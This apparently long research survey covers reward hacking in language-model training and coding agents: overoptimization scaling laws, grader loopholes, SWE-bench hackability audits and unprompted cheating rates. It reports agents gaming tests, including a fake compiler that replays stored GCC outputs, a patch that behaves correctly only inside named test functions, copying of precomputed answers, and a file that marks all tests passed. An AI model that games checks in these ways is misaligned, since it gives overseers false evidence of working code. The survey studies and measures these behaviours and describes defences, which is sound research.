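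Three of the four misweighted proxies were harmless, compared with one of the five that replaced a quantity or narrowed its scope. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a proxy is safer when it includes every consideration, even with the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues wrote all nine to be flawed, so the failure rate of five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

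### Reward models and the point where optimization stops helping

Pan's rewards were formulas, but developers of language models often use a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

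Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers replaced them with those of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy model and used the gold model to check the results.

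Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, a form of repeated sampling that keeps whichever of n answers has the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the original policy, averaged over the optimized policy's answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence.

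For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n answers, the density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so

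KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

Gao and colleagues then looked for formulas that fitted the gain in gold score, R. For best-of-n they found

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both are fitted constants whose values differ by method and proxy model.

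With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25, so ln n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400.

| Answers drawn, n | KL | d | Gain in gold score, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising down the table because a larger sample can only improve the best score in it. The gold score peaks and then falls slowly. With these constants, an operator would have to draw about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain in gold score. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial model, since its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of n.

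The best-of-n formula also passed a test of prediction: the researchers chose it using samples of up to 1,000 answers, before they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. It predicted how much optimization would hurt but could not identify which flaws in the reward model would cause the damage.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score declines because optimized answers leave the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. They suspect this because simple noise would not produce a decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high proxy scores would select partly for quality and partly for luck, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall.

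As the proxy models grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, a common safeguard, worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that exploitation of the proxy increased with more optimization but not with a more capable policy, which complicates the claim that stronger optimizers hack more. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected its gold score to peak much sooner, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between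 proxy and gold score, which indicates how much a policy is exploiting the proxy, was also almost the same.

One likely reason for the contrast with the traffic experiments is that both language models could already write the kind of answer the reward model overrated, whereas only the larger traffic networks found the policy of blocking the ramp. But Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

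Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as length, so a weaker model can exploit a crude flaw more than a stronger one does. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), best-of-n sampling did more damage when the proxy model had learned from fewer or noisier labels.

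Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxy models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K, the KL divergence that the designer allows. The gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimization risks making the answers worse. Doubling the useful K therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

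### Larger policies under the same flawed reward

Experiments from 2026 give conflicting answers on policy size, and the kind of flaw seems to explain much of the conflict.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria it credited. The researchers used three stronger models to check the grader, and counted the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous check but that all three stronger models rejected.

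When a policy with 7 billion parameters was trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and ended about 25 points higher. Longer training increased the exploitation, but a larger policy did not, much as Gao's team had found. The grader's typical errors were also easy for any fluent model to trigger. For instance, the grader accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic.

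The loss was real, since the 7-billion-parameter policy also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score there peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a more accurate grader, the wrongly credited share did not rise, staying between 15% and 21%. Even so, judges who assessed the answers without the list of criteria preferred the untrained model's. The better grader could not correct for qualities the criteria left out, such as conciseness.

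Model size mattered a great deal in Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that left three loopholes open. A program could return an object that compares as equal to everything, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The prompt mentioned none of these. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests but less than 10% on the complete ones.

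With the same reward and amount of training, the final hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% by about step 100, then fell to 12% while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. Hacking became frequent only around step 164, so someone who stopped at step 100 would have judged the reward sound.

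Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward in the middle of training. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one and within 60 steps was exploiting it in 49% to 61% of answers, depending on which one they left open. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but when they brought the flawed tests back 80 steps later, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. Training on the complete tests had suppressed the behaviour without erasing what the model had learned, so the later search was much shorter than the first.

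*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model learned to cheat did not depend only on its size. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model changed the target to a number it could reach.

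The researchers then took the models that had not learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached peak hack rates of 80–90%. The similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and smaller models stayed below 20%.

Smaller models could also cheat. In a follow-up, the researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions with a larger share of cheats. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time, even when only 5% of its training examples were cheats. Rewriting a test file takes little skill, so the obstacle was that the model seldom tried it. How often a model tried it depended at least as much on the earlier training data as on size.

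### A test suite with natural leaks

In all of these coding and traffic experiments, the researchers built the flaw into the reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead used existing flaws in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass those tests. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

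Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 problems, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward and keeping everything else identical. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang then tested both versions on 292 problems that neither had seen in training, using extra tests to grade the solutions. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before seeing any results, and also decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

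The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On the unseen problems, the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75. By the preregistered standard, the leak did little harm. But both versions improved by only two to three points on the unseen MBPP problems, so a loss of 0.75 would still be a noticeable part of the gain from training.

The policy did not learn to exploit the tests more as training went on. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failing programs and judged 48% to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, unfair inputs or time limits.

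Most of the wrong programs were not new either. For 9 of the 11 problems where such errors were most persistent, untrained models produced the same wrong results at least as often as trained ones, among wrong programs that passed the weak tests. Zhang concludes that the tests let existing mistakes through and that the models did not learn new ones from them. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise for one of them.

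This looks very different from the collapse that Beigi's team saw, even though both experiments used incomplete tests for Python programs. The first difference is how widely a loophole applies. An object that equals everything passes the tests for every problem, so each success makes the trick more likely on all of them, whereas a wrong program that passes the three tests for one MBPP problem works only on that problem. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, so there was no single trick to reinforce.

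Whether training favours a loophole also depends on how much it earns compared with the intended solution. Stopping on the ramp earned more than merging, so training would favour stopping once a traffic policy found it. On MBPP, a wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one, so training favours neither when the model produces both for the same problem. In this equal-scores case, loopholes are reinforced mainly where correct solutions are scarce. In 12% to 14% of the batches with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the reward went to wrong programs.

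The third difference is the strength of the optimizer. Zhang's main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. This was also the smallest model Beigi and colleagues tested, and it hacked only 8% of the time even with three planted loopholes. Zhang's experiment therefore leaves the main question open, because the leaky tests may be harmless or the model may have been too weak to exploit them. Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and running a model ten times larger on the same two sets of tests would help settle the question.

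### Which errors a policy can learn to use

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how grader errors affect training by adding mistakes to an otherwise perfect grader for arithmetic problems. When the mistakes were random, training took longer but reached about the same final performance, because the policy had no consistent error to exploit.

They then made the grader accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly still did the sum properly, but it stopped improving early because it earned full reward whether or not its answer was right. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program and then invent its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and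 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader.

Egashira and colleagues repeated this with many three-token phrases and found that the result depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers, but only limited the model's improvement if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers disappeared during training and did no harm.

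The grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In one test, the grader at first accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number, above or below. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the results got worse because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. In the coding runs of *SimHack* (2026), a higher rate of hacking before training did not always bring an earlier takeover.

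Gupta and Joshi also take the view, based on their 58 studies, that the damage from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. This fits the mixed results on policy size. A larger policy makes a difference when the loophole is hard to find or carry out, and much less when any fluent answer can trigger it.

The evidence for this is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. For agents that use tools on long tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders but no training experiments.

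## Weaker and stronger attackers set against the same coding tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tells the model to cheat in order to separate its ability to hack from its inclination to do so. The experiment keeps the tests and prompt fixed and changes only the attacking model, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. In search terms, this varies the quality of the proposals.

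The two models differ widely in coding ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Sonnet 5, itself newer than Sonnet 4, scores 10.3%.

### The benchmark and the rule for an exploit

The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task starts from an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a change. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others pass before and after the fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The gold patch is the fix that the project's own developers adopted.

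Before releasing the benchmark, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks, with three people labelling each one. The developers rated how clearly the issue described the problem and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They did not have to rate whether the tests would accept invalid solutions, although they could mention easily gamed tests in a free-text field. This careful design review therefore mostly looked for the opposite fault from the one Rajan measured.

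Rajan asked the attacking model for incorrect patches that would pass the tests, then ran each patch in the project's own test system. A patch counts as an exploit only if it passes and behaves differently from the gold patch when run. The check for different behavior discards any patch whose changed lines match the gold patch, then runs the remaining patches and the gold patch on the same probes (short test programs written by a language model) and compares the results. A task is hackable if it has at least one exploit.

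### What the exploits looked like

One of the tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Hunwicks reported in *HttpResponse doesn't handle memoryview objects* that Django mishandled a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to raw binary data. A web response built from a memoryview of "My Content" contained a description of the object's place in memory instead of the text. The official fix, *Fixed #30294 -- Allowed HttpResponse to accept memoryview content*, converts any memoryview to ordinary bytes. The new test uses a single input, a memoryview of the word "memoryview", and checks that the same word comes back.

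Sonnet 4 wrote three patches that pass the tests. One returns the word "memoryview" for every input. Another decodes the data as text and encodes it again, which fails on binary data that is not valid text. The third uses a different Python function to do what the gold patch does.

| Patch | Test input, "memoryview" | Issue's input, "My Content" | Binary data that is not valid text |
|---|---|---|---|
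| Gold patch | Right | Right | Right |
| Returns a fixed word | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Decodes and re-encodes | Right | Right | Error |
| Uses another function | Right | Right | Right |

The last patch is simply a correct solution, and without the execution check it would have counted as a hack.

A more blatant exploit targeted Astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy used to convert a certain kind of array automatically when a user put it in a table, and the gold patch deletes the code that does so. Sonnet 4's patch keeps the conversion and skips it only if one of two test functions is named in the chain of functions currently running. The required behaviour therefore appears only inside those two tests, and users still get the old conversion.

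### The stronger attacker broke more tasks

Rajan used 49 tasks. Sonnet 4 broke 11 of them, or 22.4%. Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tasks in three runs and broke 57.8% on average, or about 28 tasks per run. Across the three runs, it broke 35 of the 49 tasks at least once.

The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 36% for 11 out of 49, and about 43% to 70% for 28 out of 49.

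The repeated runs also give some evidence about the number of attempts, the other part of search strength. If every task had the same 57.8% chance of breaking in each run, three runs would break 1 − 0.422³ of them, or about 92%, which is 45 tasks, but only 35 broke. The three runs produced about 85 successes, an average of 2.4 per broken task, so a task that broke once usually broke again. The chance of breaking varied widely between tasks, as it did for the mathematics problems in the first section. Two more runs by the same model added about seven tasks to the 28, whereas replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 added about 17 to the 11.

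Suppose a designer had used Sonnet 4 to predict which of the 49 tasks could be broken, and had removed the ones it broke. Sonnet 5.5 would still have broken at least 24 of the remaining 38 in some run. Sonnet 4 broke fewer than a third of the 35 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 broke.

### How many of the exploits were really wrong

Rajan lists all 25 of Sonnet 4's patches that passed the tests. They covered 14 tasks, all of which Rajan counted as hackable in the first version of the paper, from June 2026. The execution check later showed that seven of the 25 patches were equivalent to the gold patch. For three tasks, the only passing patches were among those seven, so the count fell to 11.

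The remaining 18 patches all behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one probe, but that does not always make a patch wrong. Rajan also read each patch and judged 11 genuine exploits and seven borderline. In one borderline case, the issue asked Django to handle an empty list of fields correctly. The gold patch handles any empty collection, while Sonnet 4's patch handles only an empty list, as the issue literally requested. If only the genuine exploits count, Sonnet 4 broke eight tasks, or 16%.

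An earlier study had the same difficulty with patches from ordinary coding tools. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used a language model to write tests that would distinguish a passing patch from the gold patch. They found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch. They examined 77 of these by hand and found that only 28.6% of the 77 were certainly incorrect. Many of the others implemented the same idea slightly differently, often because the issue did not specify every detail.

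A stricter rule requires the exploit to differ from the gold patch on an input stated in the issue, so the difference can't be dismissed as a matter of taste. Under this rule, the stronger attacker's share of hackable tasks was 21.8%. In the list of Sonnet 4's exploits, four of the 49 tasks (8.2%) have one that meets the rule. Both rates are much lower than before, but the stronger attacker's is still well above Sonnet 4's. The rule also misses some real faults, such as the Django patch that decodes and re-encodes its input. That patch gives the right answer for "My Content" but fails on the binary data that the user wanted to send.

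When Rajan withheld the gold patch from the attacker, the rate fell to 32.0%. A correct fix probably helps an attacker by showing which code matters and providing something to partly imitate. An agent trained or tested on these tasks normally wouldn't have the patch, so 57.8% may overstate how exposed the tests are in normal use.

The attackers were told to write incorrect solutions, but 28 of their 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the real fix, even though they hadn't seen the gold patch. They may have solved the problem by accident or memorized the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents such memorization. Given a fragment of one Django issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the gold patch adds. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the code that the Astropy gold patch deletes, including the comment above it. OpenAI has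 stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of this memorization.

Accidental solutions can distort comparisons of weak and strong attackers. A stronger model is better at fixing bugs and may remember more fixes, so it will produce more correct patches when asked for wrong ones. If an audit counted every passing patch as a hack, its hackability rate would rise with the attacker's ability even if the number of real exploits stayed the same. The execution check removes most of this error. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which alternates attacks with repairs, used a language model judge for a similar purpose, and the judge classed only 75% of 4,848 passing attacks as hacks.

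### Ordinary submissions to the same tasks

The audit measures what the tests would accept, and Rajan also checked whether ordinary agents benefit from weak tests. He compared 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, using the task-by-task results that coding agents' developers publish. In the June version, the average submission solved 25.6 percentage points more of the flagged tasks than of the others. Flagged tasks might be easier, so Rajan also compared tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had rated as similarly difficult. The gap shrank to 14.1 points, and it favoured the flagged tasks in 123 of the 134 submissions. Rajan took this as evidence that models were producing wrong patches that passed.

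In the November 2026 version, Rajan attributes most of the gap to whether a task can be passed at all. An attacker can flag a task only by passing its tests. If the tests reject every reasonable solution, no attacker passes, so the task goes into the unflagged group, and the ordinary submissions fail it too.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose agents never cheat and solve 60% of all passable tasks. All 14 flagged tasks are passable, so the agents solve 60% of them. If seven of the 35 unflagged tasks are impossible, the agents solve 60% of the other 28, which is 48% of the group. The two groups' solve rates then differ by 12 points, even though no agent cheated.

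Tasks like these are common in the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the full 500. In one, the tests import a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Difficulty ratings don't correct for this, because the reviewers assumed the task was sound when they estimated how long a fix would take.

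*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested patches that ordinary agents had submitted. It strengthened the benchmark's tests and reran the patches of the 30 best agents against them. About one in five patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. Weak tests therefore inflate real scores, but this figure includes honest mistakes.

### Ability to cheat and inclination to cheat

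Rajan's prompt told the attackers to cheat, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% does not show whether Sonnet 5.5 would cheat more than Sonnet 4 in ordinary work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science and mathematics benchmarks, found that weaker models resorted to hacks more often when they could not solve a problem properly. When stronger models did hack, their answers were more likely to count as correct.

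The attackers also knew details of the tests, which the benchmark normally hides from agents. Several exploits contain the names of test functions or values that appear only in the tests. An agent could do the same in a training environment that exposes its tests, but the rate is weak evidence about an agent that has to guess them.

Even as a measure of ability, the comparison has weaknesses. It covers only two models from one company, so it can't show that the rate rises steadily with ability or that other model families follow the same pattern. The models also differ in their training data, and Sonnet 5.5 may have memorized more about these tasks. Some of the improvement may come from more reliable formatting, since an attacker has to write its patch in a format that the test system can apply. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the percentages may not hold for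 the other ten.

The probes, which a language model wrote, could make the exploit count too low or too high. If they included no input that revealed a patch's error, the check would treat the wrong patch as equivalent to the gold patch. If they included an obscure input that no user cares about, the check would count a harmless difference as an exploit.

The type of attack also matters. Rajan's attackers mostly exploited gaps in what the tests checked, while *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) attacked the scoring process. It used a single file, identical for every task, to change each test result to a pass, and this worked on all 500 tasks. The same benchmark can therefore be 22%, 58% or 100% hackable, depending on the attacker and the method, so a low rate from last year's attacker offers little assurance about this year's models.

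## Coding agents given ordinary tasks: why the benchmarks disagree

Developers want to know how often a coding agent will cheat unprompted on an ordinary task, and whether a stronger agent is safer or riskier. Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict, partly because researchers have counted different things as cheating.

### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, 59 per task on average, that check one feature at a time. Held-out tests combine the features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need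 all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Zhao and colleagues ran each agent inside one of three outer search strategies, which repeatedly prompt it to improve its program. Linear revises one program step by step and submits the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program, but keeps the version with the best score on the visible tests. AIDE, which three of the four researchers had helped develop, grows a tree of versions and builds on the one with the best visible score.

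Almost every agent eventually passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge), had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

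The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. Codex and Claude Code started with fairly small gaps that widened in later steps. This comparison keeps the tests and the model fixed while increasing the number of candidates, so it is direct evidence about the effect of stronger search.

None of the three search strategies was reliably better than the others. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out score, but it gave OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, its largest gap. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three strategies.

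One run shows how a search can select a cheat. The task was to write a C compiler, which translates C source code into something a computer can run. Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because it had the higher visible score.

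### Incompetence also produces a gap

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but a weak agent can fail held-out tests without gaming the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent always tries to do the job properly and gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It passes about 95% of the tests that check one feature. It passes a held-out test that combines five features only if all five work, which happens about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

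| Chance of getting each feature right | Gap when held-out tests combine 5 features | Gap when they combine 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (weaker agent) | 18 points | 35 points |
| 98% (stronger agent) | 8 points | 16 points |

These honest agents reproduce both of the benchmark's main trends. The stronger agent has the smaller gap, and the gap grows when more features have to work together, as they do in larger programs. The real models' visible scores differed very little, so ranking the models by gap is almost the same as ranking them by held-out score.

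The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each database feature, with no shared record of which columns belonged to which table, so queries that combined features broke. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. This is an unintended solution, but it isn't evidence that the agent was inclined to cheat.

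Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests those combinations were simply hard to get right.

Held-out tests may add little to the detection of deliberate cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that adding held-out tests brought only minimal improvement. SpecBench is good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. Its smaller gaps for stronger models may mostly mean those models are better programmers.

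### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

A more direct way to measure inclination is to give models the chance to take a particular dishonest action and count how often they do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in eight settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a model has three tries at a programming problem where one test has a wrong expected answer, so a program can pass every test only by giving that answer.

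They tested four pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in these settings. Each pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, which rewards correct answers reached by working through a problem in writing. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The 32% rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the rate rose by at least 56% in the other three.

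On average, the rate quadrupled in the three coding settings and rose by 43% in the other five. The models had done much of their reinforcement learning on code, so they may have learned to exploit tests during that training. But one of the coding settings is the task with the empty description file, where some models were too weak to cheat before the training, so part of the rise may be due to greater ability.

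In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found a larger difference between two related models. Thirteen models worked on tasks with several steps, such as searching server logs for the cause of a fault or making a program run faster. The tasks could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, and the prompt mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring. Thaman used fixed rules to check each agent's log for six kinds of exploit, including reading stored answers, altering the scoring code and inventing the results of a step. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions did not mention and copied them in two tool calls, instead of the roughly eight needed to solve the task honestly.

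DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the difference is in the same direction as in the four pairs.

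Thaman's samples are too small to make much of the differences among models with exploit rates near zero. According to the stated sample sizes, each model had at most 95 scored attempts in any family of tasks, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least 1%. Yet some reported rates for a family are as low as 0.3%. The gap between the two DeepSeek models is far too large for this to matter.

Letting a model reason longer when it was used had a weaker effect on cheating than training it to reason. Six models cheated more at high effort than at low, but each had at least one setting where more effort reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. Extra reasoning can help a model notice a loophole, but it can also lead the model to reject a shortcut it would otherwise have taken.

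### Harder tasks and harder shortcuts

Thaman also made a harder variant of each task, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, decoy files and extra hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, as expected from the formula p/(p + q) when honest solutions become scarcer. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 1.8% could be chance in a sample this size, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

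Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, saw the same pattern in text-based games. They planted loopholes in the games and had software record whenever an agent used one, so they needed no judge to detect cheating. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the agent could find a file containing the answer or exploit a bug that completed any short guess with letters from the secret word. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. For most of the five models, cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

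The impossible tasks built by Zhong and colleagues are the extreme case, because their tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. In one version, a single test is changed to require a wrong answer, such as 5 when the instructions imply that a function should return 4. In the other, the correct test stays and a contradictory one is added. A language model wrote the changes. For the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, the researchers then discarded any altered test that either the official fix or the unrepaired program could pass.

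GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but on only 2.9% of similar tasks made from short programming puzzles. The SWE-bench tasks are more complex, but that may not fully explain the gap, because the agent also had more tools and files to work with.

Cheating rates also depend on whether agents can decline a faulty task. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag such a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with pairs of contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

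Models also cheat less when the loophole is harder to reach. Roth and colleagues put the Wordle answer in a file and made it harder to get at over six levels. The prompt gave the file's location at the easiest level, while at the hardest the file was encrypted in a crowded set of folders and the key was stored elsewhere. Cheating fell steadily as the difficulty increased.

Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5, read the answer every time at the easiest level, where the prompt gave its location, and never at any higher level. A benchmark that included only the higher levels would show neither model reading the answer. At the easiest level, however, an agent might take the mention of the file as permission to read it. The prompts also did not forbid looking through the folders, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

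Designers can use the same effect as a defence. Thaman restricted file access, protected the scoring files, checked each step and tightened the output rules. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures closed loopholes that Thaman already knew about, so the result does not show how well they would work against new ones.

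Instructions are a weaker defence. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning against cheating, models cheated in 37.1% of passes, for example by finding a published solution online. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheats shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since planted loopholes in ordinary coding tasks to test whether a prompt can also prevent exploits that its writer did not foresee.

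### Newer models from different developers

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks. But among Anthropic's models, the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's newer models improved less.

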